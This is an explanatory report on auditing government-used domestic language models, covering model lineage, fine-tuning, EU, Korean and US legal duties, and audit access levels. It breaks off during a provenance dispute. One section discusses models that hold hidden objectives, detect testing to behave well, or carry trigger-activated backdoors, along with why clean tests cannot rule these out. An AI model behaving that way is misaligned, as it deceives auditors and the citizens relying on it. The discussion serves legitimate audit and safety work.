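# Auditing a Domestic AI Model for Government Use and the Limits of Inspecting Its Internals

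## What it means to audit a national language model

A language model is a computer program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. A national or domestic language model is one that a developer or government presents as the country's own, whether a domestic team trained it from scratch or adapted it from a model made elsewhere. An auditor examines the model on behalf of people who did not build it, then gives a signed opinion on whether stated claims about it are true, such as the claim that it gives the same advice in Welsh as in English. The audit should produce assurance, meaning justified confidence in a claim, based on evidence that others can review.

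How much an auditor can see depends on how the government got its model. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe the options in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, a guide for governments that draws on their work on public models in Singapore and Switzerland. A government can pay a foreign company for each request, license a private copy, train a model from raw data, or adapt a model that someone else has published. An auditor of the pay-per-request service normally has black-box access and sees only inputs and outputs. A government that holds the model's files can offer white-box access, which lets the auditor look at the numbers inside the model. How much this helps the auditor depends on what those numbers are.

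### From text to activations to output

Before a language model processes text, a component called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Developers build the vocabulary from sample text, so words in a language that was scarce in the sample are split into small pieces. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, measured this effect in Nemotron 3 Nano, a model from the American chip company NVIDIA that they were adapting. Its tokenizer used an average of 3.55 tokens per word across eight Indian languages, and nearly five for Malayalam. After they added 32,000 entries to the vocabulary, the average fell to 2.18. Cost and delay both grow with the number of tokens, so speakers of a badly served language pay more and wait longer for the same sentence.

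Next the model looks up each token in a table and retrieves a list of numbers. In the model that Raj and colleagues produced, Gnani-Evon, the list is 2,688 numbers long. A stack of 52 layers then recalculates it, one layer after another. Some layers mix in information from earlier tokens, so that the list for "bank" comes out differently after "river" than after "savings"; others work on each token separately. The intermediate numbers are the activations. In simplified form, if $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the list for the token at position $i$ when it enters layer $\ell$, the layer computes

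$$h_i^{(\ell+1)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + f_\ell\left(h_1^{(\ell)},\dots,h_i^{(\ell)};\,W_\ell\right)$$

where $W_\ell$ stands for numbers that the layer learned in training. After the last layer the model compares the final list $h$ with a stored list $u_v$ for every entry $v$ in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{\,u_v\cdot h}}{\sum_{w} e^{\,u_w\cdot h}}$$

This step produces a probability for each of the 163,072 tokens in Gnani-Evon's vocabulary. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation to pick the next. Generating a paragraph of advice takes a few hundred rounds.

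White-box access gives an auditor the model's activations. Gnani-Evon produces about 140,000 of them per token, counting only each layer's output, and none is labeled.

### Weights, checkpoints and fine-tuning

The learned numbers, $W_\ell$ and $u_v$ in the formulas, are the weights. To train a model, a developer runs it on text whose continuation is known, measures how much probability it gave to the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. This is repeated many billions of times. The weights stay fixed during ordinary use, while the activations change with every text. A model with "9B" in its name has about nine billion weights, or parameters. Some models use only a fraction of their weights on any one token, so their developers quote two sizes, such as 120 billion in total and 12 billion active.

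An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Lu and colleagues point out that most models advertised as open-source are only open-weight, and that their developers may not disclose the details of their training.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. It can alter every weight, or it can leave the original weights alone and learn a compact correction to them. Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, used a popular method of the compact sort, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, to make a British model. For a weight matrix $W$, LoRA learns two thin matrices $A$ and $B$ and uses

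$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

where the rank $r$ is the width of the thin matrices and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Drayson chose $r=16$ and $\alpha=32$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 that means learning about 131,000 numbers in place of 16.8 million.

Developers save versions of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, and it matters a great deal which one the auditor examines. Raj and colleagues list ten stages between NVIDIA's checkpoint and their own release. The last was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. This stage improved mathematics, science and instruction following, but the scoring did not require answers in the language of the question. On one task, finding an answer in a passage written in an Indian language, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. The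 model could apparently still read the passages, since accuracy among answers in the right script roughly doubled, though Raj and colleagues caution that those answers are a self-selected subset. An auditor who had approved the checkpoint from one stage earlier would have missed this switch to English in the model the public received.

### Three kinds of domestic model

A domestic team can train a model from scratch, continue training a foreign base model (an existing model that the team adapts), or lightly fine-tune one. The costs differ so much that most countries will not have a free choice among these approaches. Drayson cites 39.3 million hours of processor time for Llama 3.1, a family of models that the American company Meta trained from scratch.

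Sarvam AI says it trained India's Sarvam 105B from scratch. Its *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* gives 12 trillion tokens of training text for the larger model and 16 trillion for the smaller, with all training done in India on computers provided under the government's IndiaAI Mission. *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, describes the same lineage and adds that the company's previous model, Sarvam M, was based on Mistral Small, from the French company Mistral. An auditor therefore has to establish lineage for each model separately, even when one developer made them all. "From scratch" also describes little beyond the weights, since Sarvam AI took some of its fine-tuning prompts from open datasets and used open-source models to filter the tasks for reinforcement learning.

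The Indian government values its support for Sarvam AI, in money and computing, at ₹246.72 crore (about 2.5 billion rupees), according to the Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026). The most sensitive public use it describes is a system for the authority behind Aadhaar, the national identity scheme. The system is to offer voice interaction and fraud alerts in ten languages and run on the authority's own premises. The bureau attributes this work to the company but does not say which model will run the system. Sarvam AI names only its own products as uses for its models. The 30B model runs its platform for conversational agents, and the 105B model runs its general assistant.

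Portugal's Amália, launched on 1 July 2026, is one of the national models that a domestic team made by training an existing model further. Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues (2026), in *AMALIA Technical Report*, started from EuroLLM-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model for European languages. They reworked the last phase of its pretraining with roughly 107 billion tokens, including 5.8 billion from the Portuguese web archive, then trained it on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. The three stages took about 26,000 processor-hours in total.

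Disputes over whether a model is domestic tend to depend on details such as where its base model and training data came from. Amália's base, EuroLLM, is only partly foreign, since two of Amália's authors also head the author list of the report on EuroLLM's 22-billion-parameter version. However one classifies the base, foreign influence can also enter through the training data, because Simplício and colleagues used models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba to write some of Amália's training examples. Gnani-Evon, an Indian model built on an American one, is a clearer case of a domestic model with a foreign base.

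Amália's funding and purposes are better documented than its nationality. Diário de Notícias' *IA Amália já está disponível em código aberto com reforço de investimento* reports €7 million in funding up to 2027, including €5.5 million from the national recovery plan, and plans for a 22-billion-parameter version. CNA's *Portugal launches first open-source AI model, joining Europe's sovereignty push* lists a museum guide, decision-support tools for the Navy, a lesson-planning assistant for teachers and a digital assistant to help the state deliver public services. The government plans next to build Amália into the state's digital service channels and the gov.pt mobile app, according to Diário de Notícias. The gov.pt portal has had a generative assistant since the end of 2024, but that assistant is based on OpenAI's ChatGPT model, according to *Nova assistente virtual do gov.pt facilita a interação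 dos cidadãos*, an announcement by AMA, the agency then in charge of administrative modernisation.

The UK's Jupiter-N shows how little training a domestic model may receive at home. Locai Labs, a British company, released it in April 2026. It is based on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. The LoRA run took nine and a quarter hours on eight processors, or 74 processor-hours. Amália took 26,000 processor-hours, though it is less than a tenth the size. Jupiter-N's nine training datasets include professional translations of Welsh parliamentary proceedings and legislation, Welsh conversations translated by another model, and 1,410 examples on British customs. But by Drayson's token counts, about 84% of the material is practice at operating a computer through typed commands.

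Drayson names no public funder, and there is little evidence of public-sector use. Lagonsin (2026), in *Locai Labs launches on-premises AI appliance for UK*, reports that the government's Incubator for AI is trialling the company's hardware appliance, but the first model to ship on it is a coding model, not Jupiter-N. Jupiter-N runs the company's own assistant, GB1. In *Jupiter-N-120B*, the model's published description, Locai Labs warns that the model's Welsh output has not had extensive human review and advises such review before any legal or medical use. Jupiter-N still matters for audits because Drayson offers the method as a template that any country can repeat with its own language and institutions. Many countries will be able to do so, since the method takes only 74 processor-hours.

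Auditing a national model is still hard when its developers have only lightly modified an existing one. Nearly everything Jupiter-N can do comes from weights that NVIDIA trained, so its domestic developers can vouch firsthand for only a small part of it. The auditor also can't simply adopt whatever assurance exists for the base model, because Gnani-Evon's slide into English shows that a single late stage of training can change something every user would notice.

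### An invented assistant, and three things called reasoning

In this invented example, a social insurance agency runs a benefits-advice assistant for the public. A domestic contractor built it by fine-tuning a foreign open-weight model on the national language, the country's benefits law and the agency's past correspondence. The assistant answers 200,000 enquiries a month, telling people which benefits they may claim and what documents to send, and officials decide the claims. A fault that affects one enquiry in a thousand therefore misleads 200 people a month. Some of them will never file a claim, so no official will have the chance to correct the mistake.

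When the agency's minister says that the assistant's reasoning is sound, "reasoning" could mean the computation that turns an enquiry into an answer, layer by layer, inside the model. It could also mean the chain of thought, which is the text that many models write on the way to an answer. Or it could mean the reasons that a public authority owes a citizen, which are the facts it relied on and the rule it applied, in a form the citizen can contest.

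Jupiter-N's computation is easy to distinguish from its written reasoning, because users can turn the written reasoning off and the model's layers still compute an answer, though often a worse one. On a test of following several instructions at once, Drayson measured 41.8% with written reasoning off and 73.8% with it on. The written text affects the answer because each token the model writes becomes input to the next round of computation. This does not mean that the text reports everything that shaped the answer. Some models also produce little written reasoning for an auditor to read. Simplício and colleagues, for example, removed the reasoning traces from Amália's fine-tuning data.

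All three can differ in a single enquiry to the invented assistant. A man whose employer has cut his hours asks whether he can claim a housing supplement. He gives his old monthly income, 1,900, and his new one, 1,600, and mentions that he has a temporary residence permit. The model writes that 1,900 exceeds the limit of 1,800, so he cannot claim. An auditor reruns the enquiry with both incomes lowered by a thousand, and the answer is still no. She restores the incomes and deletes the mention of the permit, and the answer becomes yes. The computation depended on the permit, which the model left out of its written reasoning. The invented country's law counts current income and sets no condition about permits, so the reasons the agency owes him are reasons why he can claim.

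Now suppose his new income had been 2,000. "No" would have been correct, and an auditor who checked only the answers would have recorded a success, even though the same fault could still produce a wrong answer for the next permit holder.

The audit runs in a fixed order. The auditor first decides which claims must be shown and what evidence could show them. She traces where the weights and training data came from, tests the model's behaviour and works out what the results can rule out, reads the model's written reasoning, and inspects its activations. She weights each method by how well it performed in trials on models with deliberately planted faults. Then she checks what the domestic fine-tuning changed, looks for hidden behaviour inherited from the base model, confirms that the model she examined is the one answering the public, and signs an opinion.

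## Turning legal duties into claims that evidence can support

Before an auditor can check a minister's promise of a trustworthy benefits assistant, the auditor has to replace "trustworthy" with statements that evidence could show to be false. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose a template for such statements, in which the model reliably does a specific thing in a specific context and an outsider can judge whether it did, using test cases the outsider controls.

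One such claim about the invented assistant might be that, on housing-supplement enquiries from the public, the checkpoint released on 1 March states eligibility correctly in at least 999 cases out of 1,000. An official can draw a sample of enquiries, apply the law to each and count the errors. Another might be that mentioning a residence permit never changes the answer where the law sets no condition about permits. The auditor's reruns have already shown this claim to be false. The minister may care most about a third claim, that the foreign developer of the base model left nothing in it that works against the country's citizens. This is much harder to test than the other two.

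The auditor can derive some of the claims to test from the law. Public bodies already owe people certain duties when they use AI, and most of these duties imply a testable claim, though the statutes rarely state it.

### European duties and their new dates

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits. The auditor should treat the assistant's classification as the first claim to check. The invented agency could argue that the assistant only gives advice and that officials decide who receives benefits. But when someone takes that advice and never applies, the assistant has, in effect, evaluated their eligibility.

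The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as benefits systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system in service before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An agency that launched a benefits assistant this autumn and left its design alone could therefore run it for almost four years before the high-risk duties applied. The agency should not count on a further delay, because, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out, the new dates are fixed and do not depend on when technical standards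 are ready.

Article 14 of the Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. Seth and Sankarapu object that the Act sets no threshold for a correct interpretation and no method for checking one, so a picture of which words the model weighted most could technically comply. An auditor can get better evidence by testing the overseers. She slips known errors into a batch of the assistant's answers and counts how many the supervising officials catch. This lets her check a claim such as "Officials catch at least nine in ten wrong refusals" without access to the model's internals. The result covers only the answers that officials read, which will be a small share when the assistant receives 200,000 enquiries a month.

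Article 27 requires a public body to assess how a high-risk system may affect fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must cover which groups the system may affect, what harms they face and what the body will do if those harms occur. The European Union's amendments let the agency reuse parts of its data protection assessment and require the Commission's AI Office to produce a questionnaire template. A completed questionnaire is good evidence that the agency considered a risk, but it provides no evidence that the model avoids that risk. The auditor can still use it to identify groups for testing. If the agency listed temporary residents as a group at risk, for example, the auditor can test the claim that the model treats them equally.

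Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. They can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The man whose employer cut his hours would probably get nothing from this right. He did not apply because the assistant told him he could not claim, so no official made a decision that needs explaining. If he had applied and an official had refused him based on the assistant's note, the agency would owe him an explanation. That explanation would be false if it repeated the model's written reasoning about income, because the computation depended on his permit. The claim to test is that the reasons the agency gives are the ones that determined the result.

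The right in Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and the Omnibus does not amend it. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the part of the Act that classifies benefits systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027, so probably no one could rely on the right before then.

The older General Data Protection Regulation also gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, which the EU's Court of Justice clarified in February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court ruled that the customer could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Handing over a formula would not meet this requirement, but it could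 be enough to explain to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

This right covers only decisions that a machine makes alone, so it would not cover a benefits claim that an official really decides. An auditor can still use the Court's test of what different data would have changed. She can do this with black-box access, by deleting the permit from the enquiry and running it again.

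Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the underlying general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks, when the developer's documents leave doubt about compliance or when the Commission is investigating a Europe-wide risk. The Commission can require access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. Its power to fine developers has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500. A national auditor has no such power over a foreign developer, and she can't assume that the Commission has used its own on the base model she is examining.

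The Omnibus also gave the AI Office powers over finished systems, including the power to order access and explanations, inspect premises and appoint outside auditors. These powers apply mainly where the same company made both the model and the system. The hypothetical contractor built its assistant on another company's model, so national authorities would ordinarily still supervise it.

### South Korea and the United States

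South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, classifies systems that public bodies use to decide who qualifies for public services as high-impact AI. Operators of high-impact AI must manage risks, provide human supervision, keep documentation and, as far as is technically feasible, explain the system's results and the main criteria behind them. The feasibility condition could excuse operators of language models from the duty to explain, since nobody can yet list with confidence the criteria behind a particular answer. An auditor would do better to follow the European Court's approach and report which changes to the facts change the result.

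In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21. It gave federal agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency without access to the model or its data may test by querying the service, or by sending test data to the vendor and receiving the results. Results from the vendor are weak evidence for outsiders, because the vendor is testing its own product.

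A presidential order of July 2025 added that language models bought by agencies should be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and discouraged agencies from demanding the weights. "Neutral" is about as vague as "trustworthy", but part of its meaning can be expressed as a claim of equal treatment, such as that the model summarises bills from opposing parties with equal accuracy.

### When a fine-tuner takes on a provider's duties

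European law distinguishes the model from the system people use, which also includes the interface, the instructions and any filters. A domestic team can become the legal provider of either, but the thresholds for doing so differ greatly.

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification and include documenting the added training data. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose from roughly $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations of training, so the threshold for a modifier is at least about $3.3\times10^{22}$ operations.

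Light fine-tuning does not come close. Even if each of Jupiter-N's processors had managed $5\times10^{15}$ operations a second, which is generous, 74 processor-hours come to about $1.3\times10^{21}$ operations, or one twenty-fifth of the minimum. Amália had far more domestic training and still appears to fall short. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, its main training phase took

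$$6 \times (9\times10^{9}) \times (1.07\times10^{11}) \approx 5.8\times10^{21}$$

operations, about a sixth of the minimum. Many national models will therefore have no domestic company with a legal duty to document the model itself.

The threshold for becoming the system's provider is much lower. Whoever develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it into service under their own name is its provider, however little training they did. If the invented assistant carries the agency's name, the agency may well be the provider, not the contractor. If the system is high-risk, its provider must produce technical documentation for all of it, including the parts a foreign company trained.

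The European Union's amendments try to help with this by requiring the supplier of a model used in a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source suppliers are exempt, except for general-purpose models. On paper, then, a company that publishes the weights of a general-purpose model must cooperate with those who build high-risk systems on it. But a small contractor seems unlikely to get such an agreement from a foreign developer when it has only downloaded the developer's model. The auditor should ask to see the agreement and, if none exists, record which documents are missing as a result.

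### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) sorts auditors' access into levels, using three terms from security and software testing. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next token. White-box access gives the auditor the model's weights and activations, and allows them to fine-tune the model and compute its gradients, which measure how much a result would change if each internal number changed slightly.

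Casper and colleagues add the term "outside-the-box access" for access to documentation, training data, code, deployment details and the developer's own test results. They also add "de facto" white-box access, a compromise for secretive developers in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights.

Some researchers argue that black-box access alone is too weak for a rigorous audit. An auditor can never test all possible inputs, so she has to guess which ones matter. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the fault. The auditor also can't tell whether a safe answer came from the model or from a filter around it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, on the grounds that its results show how the system would behave in practice. Both points apply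 to a public service. An auditor who worked only on downloaded weights could miss a broken filter in the agency's own software, which is part of the system the public uses.

A government that adapts an open-weight model has white-box access by default. It can read activations, fine-tune a copy to see what emerges, or run a million test enquiries without anyone's permission. It also has the base model, so it can compare the model before and after domestic training.

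But open weights leave out nearly everything in the outside-the-box category. Casper and colleagues' list of the methods each level of access permits shows that white-box access does not let an auditor evaluate the training data or the developer's methods. A download includes the training data, intermediate checkpoints or internal safety test results only if the developer chose to publish them. It also omits the instructions and filters that the contractor later added. The contractor can supply the instructions and filters, along with full records of the domestic fine-tuning.

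### Four types of claim

Once the duties are written as claims, most fall into a few types. The table gives an example of each for the benefits assistant.

| Type of claim | Example | Evidence that would suffice | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capability is present | The assistant can explain the housing supplement in the national language | Repeated correct answers to new questions | Black-box, plus enough documentation to show that the questions were not in the training data |
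| A failure rate is below a figure | At most 1 in 1,000 answers on eligibility is wrong | A random sample of real enquiries, marked against the law and large enough for the figure | Black-box access to the running system, plus its logs |
| Two groups are treated alike | Temporary and permanent residents with the same entitlement get the same answer | Paired enquiries that differ only in residence status, plus error rates for each group | Black-box, plus records of who sends enquiries |
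| A hidden objective is absent | The model never steers some applicants away from benefits on purpose | No agreed standard exists; the best case combines training history, behavioural tests and inspection of internals | White-box and outside-the-box |

Capability claims are the easiest to support, because successes prove them. If the assistant correctly answers two hundred new questions in the national language, auditors don't need to inspect its internals to know that it can. Failures prove much less, because a model that produces nothing dangerous under test may still be able to. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning a copy to look for dormant abilities.

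Claims about how a system treats different groups need care. Seth and Sankarapu treat bias as a question that behavioural evidence can settle, but Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. A system with the permit fault would pass such a test if most of the temporary residents in the auditor's sample earned too much to qualify, because "no" would be the right answer for them and the group's error rate would be low. Paired enquiries would expose the fault, but only if the auditor thought to vary the permit.

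### Why clean tests cannot show that a hidden objective is absent

The last row of the table is different in kind, and Seth and Sankarapu explain why. Their argument runs as follows.

1. A behavioural test produces a record of the model's outputs on inputs that the auditor chose.
2. A model could have a hidden objective and still give, on all of those inputs, the same outputs as a model without one.
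3. The two models would then leave identical records.
4. A record that both models would produce equally well cannot tell the auditor which of them she has.
5. So a clean behavioural record cannot establish that a hidden objective is absent, however many tests it contains.

The rule for updating probabilities makes it easier to see how much rests on the second step. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the model has a hidden objective, $C$ that it is clean, and $R$ a record of $n$ tests, all passed. Then

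$$\frac{P(H\mid R)}{P(C\mid R)}=\frac{P(R\mid H)}{P(R\mid C)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(C)}$$

Suppose a model without a hidden objective always passes, and a model with one fails each test independently with probability $s$. The first fraction on the right is then $(1-s)^n$. If $s$ is one in a thousand, passing 10,000 tests reduces the odds of a hidden objective by a factor of about 22,000. If $s$ is zero, the fraction stays at 1 and passing the tests doesn't change the odds.

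The argument is therefore decisive against a model that hides perfectly, but much weaker against one that sometimes fails to hide. Realistically, $s$ could be close to zero in two ways. The model may detect that it is being tested and behave well during the test; Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models distinguished tests from real use. Or it may contain a backdoor, which stays hidden as long as the tests lack the trigger, even if the model can't detect testing. A ten-token trigger could be any of about $10^{52}$ sequences from Gnani-Evon's vocabulary, so no test suite will include the right one by chance.

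Ordinary faults are not hidden this way. The permit fault, for example, can appear whenever a permit holder within the income limit writes in, so behavioural tests are a good way to find it.

The equation also contains $P(H)/P(C)$, the odds of a hidden objective before testing began, which no test of outputs affects. These odds depend on who trained the weights, on what data, and who could have interfered. An auditor with good evidence about these can lower the odds even where behavioural tests cannot.

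Seth and Sankarapu think access to the model's internals is necessary, but they do not claim it is enough to solve the problem. An audit team restricted to a programming interface failed to find a planted fault that better-equipped teams found. But the same five steps also work against internal evidence. A model might hide an objective in a form that a given probe (a simple classifier that reads one property from the activations) does not detect, and the probe's readings would then match those from a clean model. Seth and Sankarapu call a version of this the strongest objection to their proposal.

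The proposal would require a developer to supply all three of the following kinds of internal evidence: a probe, a patching experiment that identifies which components a behaviour depends on, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent verifier would reproduce all three within a fixed computing budget, judge them against thresholds set in advance, and publish the result whatever it was. The probe, for example, would have to rank a random positive case above a random negative one at least 95% of the time.

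This is a sensible design, but it would not rule out a hidden objective. The pilot accepts only claims with a decidable outcome, and Seth and Sankarapu give the example that a model refuses to help with biological weapons. A successful pilot would show that the refusal has a traceable mechanism inside the model, but the model could still have an unrelated hidden objective.

Governments with open-weight base models are better placed to try the method than the companies Seth and Sankarapu had in mind. Seth and Sankarapu consider probes and small patching experiments feasible now on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, a range that includes Amália. They call the before-and-after comparison aspirational, partly because closed developers will not want to share their base weights, but a government that adapted an open-weight model already has those weights.

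### Fragile assurance and the audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. When a contractor reports 99.9% accuracy to an agency from a private test set, outsiders cannot reproduce the check. A minister who cites ten thousand clean answers as proof that the model has no hidden loyalties is using the wrong kind of evidence. Either claim may be true, but both are fragile because people rely on them more than the evidence warrants.

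Their other term, the audit gap, is the difference between the level of access that a law's accepted evidence assumes and the level that independent evaluators can get. They rank both on a ladder that rises from behavioural access through documentation, grey-box access and white-box access to inspection by the state. If $A_i$ is the level that law $i$ assumes and $V_i$ is the level available, a gap exists when $V_i < A_i$. They adapted the ladder from Casper and colleagues, who treat documentation as a separate kind of access, not a rung below grey-box, and have no level for the state.

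Seth and Sankarapu color-coded 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. Green means that independent evaluators can routinely verify what the instrument requires, amber that they could do so with special access arrangements, and red that they do not currently have the access the instrument presumes. No row in the full inventory is wholly green. Sixteen rows are amber, including South Korea's Act, and three are red: the AI Act's articles on human oversight and conformity assessment, a California law on frontier AI, and the vetoed bill that preceded it. Singapore's AI Verify testing scheme is part green and part amber, and one United Nations resolution has no code. In their text, Seth and Sankarapu mention four red rows, apparently because they count the vetoed bill twice.

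The coding deserves less weight than the argument behind it. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary legal text. Eight of the amber rows should also be green under their own definition, because they assume only behavioural access, which outside evaluators already have. Seth and Sankarapu seem to have coded these rows amber because some of the claims behind the laws need more than behavioural evidence. This is a reasonable worry, but it concerns what evidence can prove, and better access alone would not remove it.

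Both work for Lexsi Labs, an interpretability company. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025), an earlier paper from the company, described markets for certification and insurance in which interpretability would supply the evidence. The company could plausibly gain if regulators came to require such evidence. The paper also acknowledges that compelling but wrong accounts of a model's internals, which it calls "explanation theater", could give auditors false confidence. The five-step argument does not depend on who makes it, but the colour codes need more caution because they reflect the coders' judgment.

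The inventory also leaves out open-weight models, which Seth and Sankarapu say need a separate analysis. For many domestic models, access is largely a solved problem, at least for the weights, but the auditor still has to work out what can be proved from them.

### What safety cases can support

Many people who work on AI assurance would reply that governments rarely need proof of absence. Regulators of aircraft and medical devices accept a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Well-designed tests can support such a case with a probabilistic limit on failures. Seth and Sankarapu accept this for claims that break down into measurable parts, and they praise Singapore's scheme for largely keeping to such claims. They resist the comparison with aircraft when the claim is about hidden objectives, because engineers understand how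 aircraft fail, and physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet.

They also concede that the gap may partly be deliberate. Many of the laws they coded require a developer to follow a documented process rather than prove an outcome. Regulators in other fields often do the same when proof is out of reach. An auditor can certify that a developer followed such a process, but the certificate is not a finding about the model's objectives.

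For the benefits assistant, nearly all the duties in European, Korean and American law can be turned into claims about error rates, equal treatment, explanations or the performance of human overseers. An auditor can test all of these claims without having to prove that anything is absent.

The agency can also narrow the absence claim by changing the service. For example, it could include a link to apply anyway with every "no" from the assistant, and have officials decide each application without seeing the assistant's advice. An assistant with a hidden objective could still discourage some people, but it could no longer refuse anyone. The agency could measure the discouragement by calling back a random sample of those who gave up. AI control researchers build safety cases of this sort, based on limiting the harm a model could do whatever its objectives are. Seth and Sankarapu object that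 such a case holds only while the precautions work, and that some laws set requirements for the model itself. But an agency that writes its own audit terms can choose to assess the service instead.

This is harder for some other uses governments are considering. With the decision-support tools planned for Portugal's Navy, a single hidden failure at the wrong moment could matter more than average performance, and callbacks afterwards would not help. The auditor therefore has to address whether the model has hidden objectives. At most, she can sign a statement that she applied named methods to a named checkpoint, with a stated level of access, and found no hidden objectives.

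## Tracing the base model and training history

Since clean tests cannot rule out a hidden objective, the auditor also needs evidence of where the model's weights came from. The invented benefits agency's only evidence is its contractor's statement that the assistant is a fine-tuned copy of a particular foreign model. The auditor has to check this, because the contractor could have started from a different model, an older checkpoint, or a copy that someone else had already altered.

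Asking the assistant who made it won't help. Drayson notes that fine-tuned models frequently give the wrong identity because they pick one up from the base model or from another model that wrote some of their training data. He trained Jupiter-N on roughly 2,000 examples about its name, maker and origins so that it would answer correctly. A developer could use the same method to make a model answer incorrectly.

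### Configuration files and licences

A downloaded model comes with a configuration file that specifies its architecture, the number of layers and the length of the vectors passed between them. Reading the file takes a minute, and in one recent case doing so was enough to start a public dispute.

The Japanese internet company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0 on 17 March 2026. Rakuten (2026) called it Japan's largest high-performance AI model and said that GENIAC, a government programme, had paid part of the training cost. On the model's origins, the announcement said only that Rakuten had combined "the best from the open source community" with its own bilingual data, engineering and research. The model card published with the weights lists 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, but no base model. Less than a day after the release, according to the Taiwanese technology site KOCPC,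 developers found the entry "deepseek_v3" in the configuration file. The file also specified 61 layers and vectors of 7,168 numbers, which match DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

A matching configuration proves that two models have the same architecture, but anyone can copy a published architecture and train it from scratch. DeepSeek V3 is still by far the most likely base for Rakuten AI 3.0, because every reported dimension matches and Rakuten acknowledges using open-source work. An auditor who needed stronger evidence could compare the two models' weights, which are both public.

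Licences can also be evidence of a model's origin. KOCPC describes an argument over whether Rakuten had removed DeepSeek's MIT licence, which permits almost any use provided that copies keep the copyright notice and licence text. A developer who includes another company's licence admits using its work, but a missing licence doesn't show whether the developer used that work. Licences can also change between checkpoints. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license* (2025) reports that DeepSeek put V3 under the MIT licence only when it released an improved version in March 2025, so the auditor has to know which V3 a developer used before she can say which licence terms applied.

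### A 96.8% match in South Korea

South Korea has had the most public argument so far about where national models come from. In June 2025 its government announced a contest to build an independent Korean model, and in August it chose five teams. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, describe the contest as a tournament in which the state subsidises computing, data and researchers and eliminates teams about every six months. According to the Korean outlet Digital Today, the science ministry's guidance required a domestic model whose developers had done everything from design to pretraining, and excluded fine-tuned versions of overseas models.

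On 1 January 2026 Ko Seok-hyun, head of the startup Psionic AI, claimed that Upstage's entry, Solar Open 100B, broke this rule because it derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from China's Zhipu AI. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that his main evidence was a 96.8% similarity in certain LayerNorm parameters.

LayerNorm is a step that rescales a token's list of activations to a standard size and then multiplies each entry by a learned number, its gain. Developers normally start every gain at 1, and training moves them up or down from there. Ko compared the gains by cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers $a$ and $b$ point in the same direction:

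$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

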